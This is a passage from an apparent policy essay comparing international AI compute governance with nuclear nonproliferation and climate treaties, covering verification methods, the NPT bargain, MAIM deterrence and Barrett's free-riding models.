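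Re-running parts of the training is the method closest to the IAEA's sampling. A developer would save its code, data and weights at regular points during training and give inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each, which is a short string computed from the file. The string reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone alters the file later. Inspectors would then choose segments of the training at random, repeat them on trusted chips and check whether they got the same weights. If the developer had falsified 1% of the segments, checking 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. The same computation can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors would have to distinguish harmless variation from cheating.

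This method cannot reveal a training run that nobody declared. To find one, inspectors would estimate the data centre's total computation, for example from its electricity use, and compare it with the declared total. A large difference would be the equivalent of missing uranium. The estimate would need to be accurate, because chips can use a lot of power while doing little useful computation.

Neither group of researchers considers these systems ready. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could reliably verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that this would be possible after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date, but expect states to be able to evade the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. They consider whistleblower programmes the option closest to ready. The Oxford estimate of several months is so best read as the time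 needed to make a device, not the time for rival governments to trust it. The equipment for verifying the INF Treaty was in development years before anyone signed the treaty.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that on-site inspectors could make up for some of the missing technology. Governments could therefore start verification earlier if they were willing to accept much more intrusive visits.

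### Telling training from ordinary use

Many proposals would restrict training but leave companies free to run their existing models, called inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that this requires inspectors to tell the two apart. Electricity use can help them do so. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. During inference, power use depends more on when customers send requests.

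Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether a chip's power draw reveals what kind of work it is doing. They measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, ten million times a second while it ran 17 open-weight models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

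That is encouraging, but a 3% error rate is high for a large site. If it applied evenly, about 300 of 10,000 chips doing legal work would be wrongly flagged at any moment. Inspectors could remove most random errors by combining many recordings, but this would not help if an operator was deliberately disguising the work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites a separate method that uses the chip's own readings. It recognised training 98.2% of the time, but only 43% to 87% of the time in the hardest cases, after researchers had disguised the training. However, disguise may slow training, which would give inspectors more time to find it.

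A harder problem is that training is becoming more like ordinary use. Late in training, a model attempts many scored tasks, and generating those attempts uses the same kind of computation as answering a customer. Distillation also turns ordinary answers into training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, and finds no comprehensive plan for governing inference instead. Without that line, inspectors might have to examine the content of the computation, which would reveal much more about the developer's business.

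Even a perfect measurement of compute would not show whether a model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Inspectors can verify that a training run stayed below a compute limit, but someone else has to show that the limit is set at the right level.

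### Small sites and scattered training

If a government hid 3,600 H100s in an ordinary-looking building, they would draw about 5 megawatts, which satellite analysts could easily miss. Today those chips would need more than two years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the project would probably fall far behind. But after two more years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, the same chips could match the results of that run in 100 days. Methods for finding hidden sites would then become unreliable, because sites small enough to miss would be useful.

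A developer could also split one training run among many buildings. Normally the chips exchange results constantly, which requires very fast connections, but newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model and combine the changes only occasionally. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish between one developer using several data centres and a community of volunteers contributing their own machines. The first is a greater worry for a treaty between governments, since a state could organise it in secret. Thirty sites with about 1,000 H100s each would match the 29,000-chip run if they lost no efficiency, and each would draw only about 1.3 megawatts. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that splitting a cluster into units below the monitoring threshold would defeat detection by heat and electricity.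 Inspectors would have to rely on network monitoring and visits.

However, every extra site adds staff, suppliers and neighbours who might talk. If each of thirty sites had a 5% chance of exposure in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was exposed that year would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Human sources have also exposed large nuclear projects. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz before it began operating. A loyal workforce would make exposure less likely, and authoritarian governments are better placed to ensure loyalty.

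If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a cheating state would have only the chips it had hidden before the agreement began. That stock would shrink as chips failed, though better methods would make the remaining ones more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking every new chip is feasible because so few factories can make advanced chips. About a million chips may be untraceable, which is a good reason to start a registry well before anyone negotiates a treaty.

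### Daley's three warnings

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. It would be meant to warn each government of what the other was building, without capping anyone's progress.

Daley warns of three problems with verification, and his main point is that solving one can make another worse. First, a rival given a detailed log of a data centre might be able to confirm compliance, but might also learn secrets such as how the developer trains its models. Second, using AI to analyse such records would help inspectors detect violations, but would also help them infer things they were never meant to learn. Third, if the parties limit access to protect their secrets, some doubt will remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access.

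The most promising answer is to automate the inspections. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. It would check developers' encrypted files against the rules and send inspectors only the result. This would reduce the leakage that Daley describes, but no such facility exists, and each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with it.

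Baker's history of nuclear arms control also gives some grounds for optimism. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under New START, crews put soft covers over a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, most of the foreseeable obstacles to AI verification would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. He did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, which has an interest in how any such agreement works. His argument also depends on the difficult task of inventing secure, affordable ways to inspect chips.

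### Good enough to deter

Verification does not have to catch every violation. In 1988 US Secretary of State George Shultz defended the INF Treaty by telling senators, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He thought the treaty's overlapping checks were sufficient.

A simple calculation shows how much is enough. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if others catch it in time, and p is the chance that they do. Cheating is a bad bet when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × G, or when:

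p > G / (G + L)

A detection rate just above 50% is enough to deter a violation if a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, but the rate has to exceed 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. States accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. For chemical weapons, negotiators spent decades on verification before they could agree on a ban.

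The standard for AI therefore depends on what a government expects to gain by cheating. If a secret run would put it a few months ahead, moderate detection and a credible penalty might deter it. If it expects a permanent lead, almost no penalty would be large enough, and the detection rate would have to be close to 100%. Daley notes that a country expecting such a lead would have little reason to join even a warning agreement. The agreement he proposes is easier to verify because a missed declaration deprives the other side of some warning but does not leave it bound by a limit its rival has broken.

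The penalty for a violation matters as much as the chance of detecting it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. American intelligence had apparently detected the violation, but Russia denied it and kept the missile, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### Measuring emissions

Compliance with climate agreements is much easier to monitor. Burning a tonne of coal releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide, and governments and companies already record how much fuel they produce, trade and burn. Analysts can use these records to calculate a country's fossil fuel emissions, usually to within about 5% to 10%, much as the IAEA checks a uranium account. Methane leaks and forest clearance are harder to measure, but satellites detect many of the largest cases. Reports every two years are frequent enough because a few months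 of extra emissions give a state no decisive advantage.

Poor monitoring therefore explains little of the weakness of climate agreements. Every year the UN publishes how far countries' pledges fall short of what is needed, but governments still don't make up the shortfall. An AI agreement with excellent inspectors could fail in the same way if its members saw violations and did nothing.

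## Who has to agree: the nuclear club and the holders of frontier AI

When inspectors find a violation, some government has to act on it. For nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union took on most of that enforcement in the 1960s, often against their own allies. An AI agreement would need the United States and China to do something similar, and private companies hold most of the capability they would be limiting.

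### The bargain in the NPT

The treaty has eleven short articles. The main provisions in the text that UNODA publishes are these:

| Article | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| I | The nuclear-weapon states | Give nuclear weapons to nobody, and help no other state to get them |
| II | Everyone else | Do not make, accept or seek help in making nuclear weapons |
| III | Everyone else, and all exporters | Accept IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material, and export none without them |
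| IV | All members | Respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and share equipment and knowledge |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm |

Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Five qualified, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which first tested in 1964. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested too late, so they could belong to the treaty only by giving up their weapons, as South Africa did. The rule is nearly impossible to change because an amendment needs a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every treaty member on the IAEA's board.

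The treaty places firmer obligations on states without nuclear weapons than on the nuclear-weapon states. A state without the bomb must forgo it from the day it joins and let inspectors verify compliance. The nuclear-weapon states only have to negotiate about disarmament, with no deadline or inspections. Article V also offered states without nuclear weapons cheap nuclear explosions for peaceful work such as digging canals, but nobody uses it today.

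Negotiators of an AI treaty would struggle to draw a similar line between holders and non-holders. A nuclear explosion is an unambiguous event that other states can usually detect, and AI has no equivalent. A compute threshold would be clear, but more developers cross any fixed threshold each year. Negotiators could freeze the list of holders at a set date, as the NPT did, but everyone left off it would have reason to object.

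### Why the superpowers colluded

Scholars have mostly explained the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty either as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed their terms on other states, or as a grand bargain that those states accepted willingly. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that it had to be both. Forcing every state to abstain would have taken far too many resources. A purely voluntary deal would have failed because a few governments wanted the bomb whatever others did, and their neighbours might then have followed. But most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers, provided their neighbours also abstained. That left few enough holdouts for the superpowers to coerce.

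The United States and the Soviet Union had to work together to coerce other states into forgoing nuclear weapons. If Washington had stopped its allies from getting the bomb while Moscow armed its own, Washington would have weakened its side for nothing. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states.

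Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed for a nonproliferation treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. American policy was still divided in March 1963. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy sounded hopeful about talks on a shared NATO nuclear force, which he said met a European need, not an American one. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers changed their minds after trouble with France and China, allies that had recently acquired nuclear weapons and become disobedient.

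The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. He thinks the main cause was the growth of Soviet forces. While the United States was safe from attack, it could risk sharing some control of nuclear weapons with its allies. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, an ally's mistake could get them destroyed. Moscow worried most about West Germany. One Soviet diplomat said privately that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension.

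Nuti's account explains the exceptions better. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might balance China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington put its objections to Pakistan's programme aside for a time because it needed Pakistan's help. Both superpowers enforced nonproliferation except when another goal seemed more urgent.

The United States and China are more like the superpowers of the 1950s than those of 1968, because each still has reasons to want its own AI to spread. American companies earn money by selling access abroad, and Chinese companies win users by publishing their models' weights.

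### Security guarantees

Besides inspections and sanctions, which made a bomb more expensive, the system relied on security guarantees, which made one less useful. After India's test, the United States renewed its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in its own bloc, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. It is hard to say how much the American promises achieved by themselves. Hal Brands, another reviewer in Maddux, wonders whether West Germany and South Korea were reassured by the guarantee or by the American troops stationed there.

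A guarantee would be harder to design for AI. An ally under nuclear protection doesn't need its own bomb, because its protector can retaliate on its behalf. But an ally that gave up building frontier models would still want to use them in its hospitals, factories and armed forces. Its protector would have to promise lasting access, and the ally would have to believe that no later government or company would withdraw it. The United States has rewritten its main chip restrictions almost every year, which makes such a promise hard to trust.

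### Kennedy's forecast and today's nine

Kennedy gave his warning about 15 to 25 nuclear states at the same press conference in March 1963. Asterisk traces the warning to a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given him a month earlier. The study listed eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. It projected that many more might follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five.

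Four countries already had the bomb when McNamara made his list. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute now counts nine (SIPRI, 2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. McNamara's list was about half right. China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, and India and South Africa got it later, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. He did not list Pakistan or North Korea, which now have it.

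Kennedy's range implies 6 to 16 nuclear states that never appeared, and some of them probably would not have built weapons even without the NPT. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and analysts at the time generally assumed that any country able to build a bomb would build one. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation, but there were very few cases to judge from.

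The treaty was also weak at first, and Asterisk compares the early NPT to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa initially refused to join. Governments that had already decided against the bomb had the least to lose by signing, so members' good record may partly reflect which states joined rather than the treaty's effect. Kincade, in a study for the US Air Force, argues that domestic politics influenced states' nuclear decisions at least as much as outside pressure did. Security guarantees, export controls, sanctions and revulsion at the effects of nuclear war also discouraged states from building the bomb.

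There is still a reasonable case that the regime worked. Coe and Vaynman conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that it substantially reduced proliferation. They support their theory with data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or comply, which is better evidence that enforcement happened than of how many bombs it prevented. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might go nuclear, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since. The treaty probably helped, mainly by giving the great powers a rule to enforce, though nobody can say how many states it kept from going nuclear.

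The AI problem is moving much faster than the nuclear one did. One concern in McNamara's study was that bombs would become two to five times cheaper. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by the same factor in roughly 8 to 20 months.

### How stable the club is

The number of nuclear-armed states has not changed since North Korea's first test in 2006. But Kennedy also worried about who would hold the weapons. Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation* quotes his fear of nuclear weapons in the hands of countries "stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible". The Soviet Union itself collapsed in 1991, leaving weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The number of nuclear states could easily have risen, but all three gave the weapons up in return for economic and security assistance.

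The treaty has already lost one member. North Korea joined in 1985 and secretly extracted plutonium while it was a member. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal under Article X, which allows members to leave, and it tested a bomb three years later. Sanctions have not brought it back into the treaty or ended its weapons program.

Iran has stayed in the treaty. According to Perry World House, the United States and Israel have tried, so far without success, to destroy its nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate the programme away. Other governments may notice that the United States bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, and has not attacked North Korea since it acquired them. That comparison makes staying in the treaty look less safe, although attacking North Korea would have endangered Seoul, the South Korean capital, even before the North had nuclear weapons.

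The larger arsenals are also less restricted now that New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, has expired. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend it largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries about having enough weapons as China expands its forces. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal too. The NPT review conference in May failed to reach agreement, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The previous two, in 2015 and 2022, also failed.

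Members are still bound by their obligations, but all of this weakens the case for meeting them. A workshop summary from CGSR (2025), a research centre at the Livermore weapons laboratory, reports fast-growing concern that the NPT's central bargain is close to collapse. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that cooperation still serves the United States, Russia and China. That may be true, but a new arrangement would need three competing governments to restrain their allies, whereas the original needed only two.

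The nuclear club has stayed small partly because building a bomb takes years and usually attracts attention. The number of nuclear-armed states could therefore stay at nine for some time after the political bargain behind the Nonproliferation Treaty has failed, so it is a poor measure of how well the treaty is working.

### The AI club

The holders of frontier AI are mostly companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind.

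Computing power is even more concentrated by country. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had about 9%, or about 12% including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore cover around four-fifths of the total. On paper, that is an easier start than the NPT had, because Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states had to ratify the treaty before it took effect.

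The group with advanced AI will be harder to keep small than the nuclear club, because better methods keep making today's abilities cheaper. In two years, 3,600 H100s might match a training run that now takes 29,000 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost a little over $100 million, which many governments and thousands of companies could afford. Washington and Beijing together could still control the most advanced systems, but over time they would control fewer of the dangerous abilities that less advanced systems also have.

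Participants at a workshop described by FAS (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, noted that the leading role of private companies also separates AI from nuclear technology. This is more a political obstacle than a legal one. Article III of the NPT covers all peaceful nuclear activities in a member's territory, including those of private power companies, and an AI treaty could cover private AI companies too. But the nuclear-armed governments that signed the NPT in 1968 already owned the bombs they promised not to hand over. A government that promised to limit the spread of frontier AI would be restricting companies that sell it and whose engineers often understand it better than government officials do.

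Perry World House sees one advantage in AI coming from commercial companies. Some of the standards and testing methods are already public, so negotiators can refer to them more easily than to secret military programmes.

Very few people make these decisions, too. Gibbons compares the heads of frontier AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people through malicious use. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

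Comparing a company head to a president who can order a nuclear launch is useful as a warning about unchecked power, but the company head has less control over the outcome. Boards, investors and courts can intervene, and a company can withdraw a closed model if it proves dangerous. One executive's restraint achieves little if a competitor releases something similar the same month, as OpenAI did when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. A president can prevent a launch by deciding against it, whereas company heads can usually only delay a capability, so a lasting limit would have to bind all of them.

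### Mutual assured destruction

Nuclear rivals have one more source of restraint, which does not depend on a treaty. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can survive a surprise attack with enough weapons to destroy the attacker. If a country has N warheads, an attack destroys a share f of them, and missile defences stop a share d of the rest, the number that reach their targets is:

N × (1 − f) × (1 − d)

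An attack that destroyed 90% of a country's 1,550 warheads would leave 155. Even if defences stopped half of those, about 78 would get through, enough to devastate most of a large country's major cities. No sane leader would strike first if that were the result. Submarines keep the share of warheads destroyed low because an attacker cannot reliably find them.

Missile defences raise d and can make a first strike more tempting. The superpowers therefore agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their defences and so remain vulnerable. The United States left that treaty in 2002, and in January 2025 President Trump announced a much larger missile shield, the Golden Dome.

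### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think a similar standoff already exists for AI. Their concern is a state that tries to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone else. If the state kept control of such a system, it could dominate its rivals. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it finishes, and a state that expects this has less reason to start. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and describe an escalation ladder:

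| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking staff phones |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, openly attacking a data centre's systems or power supply by computer |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power stations that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

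*Superintelligence Strategy* says physical attacks are probably unnecessary and urges states to improve their cyberweapons so that nobody has to resort to missiles. It also recommends that governments explain the escalation ladder to one another, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The standoff is meant to allow time for better verification, not to last for decades.

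Under MAD, a nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while under MAIM, a state threatens to stop an AI project from succeeding. So the state has to recognise the project in time and be able to disable it.

A bid for superintelligence may be harder to recognise than a missile launch, because it could look like any other large training run. The clearest warning sign that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. But companies already use AI in their research and could hand over a little more of it each month, so there might be no obvious moment at which a rival should act. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says she thinks much of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody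 knows how close anyone is, which makes miscalculation more likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that rivals can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. Such inspections would help to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary customer services. But they also say that defining thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects have no tidy technical solution. They present MAIM as a way to avoid lengthy treaty negotiations, yet this answer relies on much the same inspections as a treaty would.

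Sabotage might also fail. Hendrycks and colleagues' model for covert action is Stuxnet, the computer worm that probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer can save copies of its weights during training and restart elsewhere. The five big American companies have enough compute for more than 500 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so disabling one site might achieve little. Secrecy also weakens the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives saboteurs cover, but a government that blames a software bug for the failure will not be deterred.

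They reply that defending a project completely is even harder. Building a huge data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, bribe its staff or threaten something else the owner values. This argument is convincing if superintelligence requires one enormous, visible site, but much less so if the developer can spread the work across many sites or needs far less compute than expected.

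The most important difference is that MAIM has no equivalent of a second strike. Under MAD, the attacker gains nothing because the victim can still destroy it, but a successful attack under MAIM sets the leader back, and the leader cannot do equal damage to a rival with a smaller AI programme. The weaker side may therefore be tempted to attack early. Deterrence under MAIM may also end if a project succeeds before anyone stops it, because its owner could then block later sabotage, whereas nuclear deterrence continues to work after both sides have the bomb.

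Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM adds to MAD rather than replacing it, so a state that is attacked can still retaliate with its other forces. That fills the gap, but only by making a fight over data centres part of a possible nuclear crisis, which might make a leader hesitate to attack at all. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and later joined the United States in bombing Iran. None of those three countries had nuclear weapons. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. This record suggests that a powerful state's AI project would be safer from physical attack than MAIM assumes, though it is weaker evidence about covert cyberattacks, which governments regularly use against powerful rivals.

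### Whether AI rivals share a vulnerability

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a study for RAND, conclude that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping further proliferation. As Hatz reports, they think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" means and why joint restraint would benefit them. This fits Nuti's account of the 1960s. At the 1963 press conference, Kennedy said that the Soviet Union "can reach the United States with a missile", and both governments had recently seen in the Berlin and Cuban crises how a nuclear war might start.

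The United States and China are still vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. James Fearon, another contributor to Perry World House, argues that even artificial general intelligence would not change this. If he is right, an AI lead would be less decisive than many people fear, and both governments could safely show more restraint. But Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI might weaken nuclear deterrence, such as by finding submarines or making missile defences work. A government that takes those possibilities seriously will be reluctant to let its rival get ahead.

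Data centres in both the United States and China are exposed to sabotage, but China is more vulnerable because American companies have about eight times as much compute to fall back on. Both countries would also suffer if someone lost control of a superintelligent system. That danger is still a forecast, whereas Soviet missiles already existed in 1963. Governments that disagree about how likely loss of control is will not make the same sacrifices to avoid it.

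The most concrete interest the United States and China share is keeping dangerous abilities from third parties. Fearon thinks advanced AI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. Hospitals, banks and power grids in both countries are exposed to criminals with capable models, much as both superpowers would have been in more danger if another twenty countries had obtained the bomb. Washington and Moscow could limit the spread of the bomb mainly by restraining other countries, but Washington and Beijing would have to start with their own companies, because those companies publish and sell the models.

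## Free-riding: why climate agreements stay weak

The superpowers could enforce the nuclear treaty partly because only a few governments insisted on having the bomb. Every country emits greenhouse gases, and nobody can force all of them to stop. A government can take another to the International Court of Justice, but according to a paper from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the accused state does not have to appear or accept the punishment. A climate agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must do better by staying in and complying than by leaving.

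### A treaty among ten countries

The economist Scott Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how much such a treaty can achieve. His model is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose ten equal countries can each make one cut in emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 4.5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. If z countries cut, then:

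payoff to a country that cuts = z − 4.5

payoff to a country that does not = z

Cutting emissions costs a country 4.5 and brings it a benefit of 1, so it loses 3.5 by cutting, however many others cut. But each country also gets a benefit of 1 from every other country's cut, so if all ten cut, each gains 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. If none cut, each gets nothing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all of them prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

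Suppose some of the countries sign a treaty and choose whatever is best for the members as a group. With four members, each cut costs 4.5 and brings the group only 4, so none of them cuts. With five, each cut brings the group 5, so they all cut. Each member then gains a net 0.5, while the five outsiders gain 5 each.

This treaty is stable because no country gains by joining or leaving. If one of the five members left, the other four would stop cutting emissions and the leaver's payoff would drop from 0.5 to zero. If an outsider joined, its payoff would drop from 5 to 1.5. A treaty with six members is unstable because any member could raise its payoff from 1.5 to 5 by leaving while the other five kept cutting. The same is true of every larger treaty, so five is the only stable size at which anyone cuts emissions.

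The treaty delivers half the possible gain (27.5 out of 55), which is not bad. But the stable size depends on the cost of a cut and not on how many countries there are. With 200 countries and the same costs, five would still sign, and they would deliver 2.5% of the possible gain. Changing the cost in the ten-country case gives an odd pattern:

| Cost of a cut | Stable number of members | Gain per country if all ten cut | Share of that gain the treaty delivers |
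|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 50% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100% |

When cutting emissions is cheap, two members are enough to make it worthwhile, so no other country needs to join. When cuts cost almost as much as they are worth, the treaty collapses unless every country takes part. The treaty therefore attracts all ten countries only when they have little to gain from it. Barrett (1994) had already reached a similarly pessimistic result with two other models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*.

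*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reviews later economic models, which change the assumptions without improving the outlook much. In a common version of the model, with quadratic costs and benefits, no more than four countries sign. Allowing countries to differ can produce large stable groups, but some members then contribute very little.

Governments deal with each other year after year, so they can threaten to stop cutting emissions as soon as anyone cheats. This threat is believable only in a small group, because in a large one carrying it out also hurts the countries that make it. If one of ten countries defects, the other nine gain 4.5 each by continuing to cut and nothing by stopping. They would rather overlook the offence, and the offender knows this. In a group of five the threat is believable, because the remaining four would lose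 0.5 each if they continued. Barrett therefore gets the same limit of five from repeated play.

He also finds that getting countries to comply with a treaty is easier than getting them to take part. The worst a member can do by cheating is stop cutting emissions, which is also what it would do if it left, so a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating. Custom in international law strongly favours honouring signed treaties but does not oblige states to sign them.

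### What is zero-sum about climate policy

Each of the ten countries gains 5.5 when they all cut, so it is wrong to call climate policy a zero-sum game, in which one country can gain only what another loses. The division of the cost, however, is zero-sum. Once governments have settled on a total, every tonne that one country avoids cutting is a tonne that another has to cut. Much of the arguing at climate summits is about this division, including how much rich countries should pay poorer ones.

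Industrial competition strengthens the incentive to free-ride. If one country taxes carbon and its neighbour does not, a steelmaker may move production across the border. The first country loses jobs, the neighbour gains them, and emissions hardly fall. In the competition for jobs, one country's loss is close to the other's gain, even though both would be better off in a cooler world.

### Three kinds of global public good

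Free-riding is not equally bad for every public good. In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett distinguishes several kinds according to whose effort determines the result. Three of them matter most here:

| What the result depends on | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Each country prefers others to do the work |
| The weakest contributor | Wiping out smallpox | One country may be unable or unwilling to do its part |
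| The single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Someone has to pay, and others may dislike how it is done |

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so one country's extra cuts can make up for another's neglect. This tempts countries to leave the cuts to others.

Containing a disease gives countries different incentives from cutting emissions. By the mid-1970s smallpox survived in only a few countries, but it could spread from any of them back to the rest of the world. Vaccinating twice as many people in France would not have made up for missing an outbreak in Somalia, where doctors found the last natural case in 1977. Each country had good reason to eliminate the disease if it expected the others to do the same. The poorest countries mostly lacked money and staff, so richer countries could solve the problem by paying, which was in their own interest.

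Some global problems can be solved by one capable country acting alone. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, the United States would gain far more from deflecting it than the mission would cost, even if it paid the whole bill. Similarly, one rich country could probably cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Other governments would then worry about side effects and who chooses the temperature, a very different dispute from the one over emissions.

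### Kyoto and Paris

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol tried to cap total emissions and divide the cap among countries. Developed countries agreed to bring their emissions about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Months before the final negotiations, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

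Barrett noticed at the time that Kyoto contained nothing to deter free-riders. Under a penalty added later, members that missed their targets had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30% added. *How to cooperate in the emissions game* describes a similar strategy, in which a country that falls short has to do more later and the others respond in proportion to the shortfall. The paper proves that under certain conditions this can sustain full cooperation, with no country or group gaining by deviating or by renegotiating the punishment. In practice, Canada's emissions were far above its target, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving Kyoto, which let it avoid the penalty. Japan and Russia stayed in but refused targets for the second period.

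Most of the countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto targets met them, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era industry after 1990. But they were too few to change the global total. World emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), or about 50% in total.

Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement, but the targets they choose for themselves are too weak. The latest emissions gap report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), published in October 2026, no longer includes a scenario that keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout. In its most ambitious remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

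| By 2035, compared with 2025 | Change in emissions |
|---|---|
| Latest pledges, carried out in full | 11% to 15% lower |
| Scenario that stays below 2°C | 24% lower |
| Scenario that returns to 1.5°C | 45% lower |

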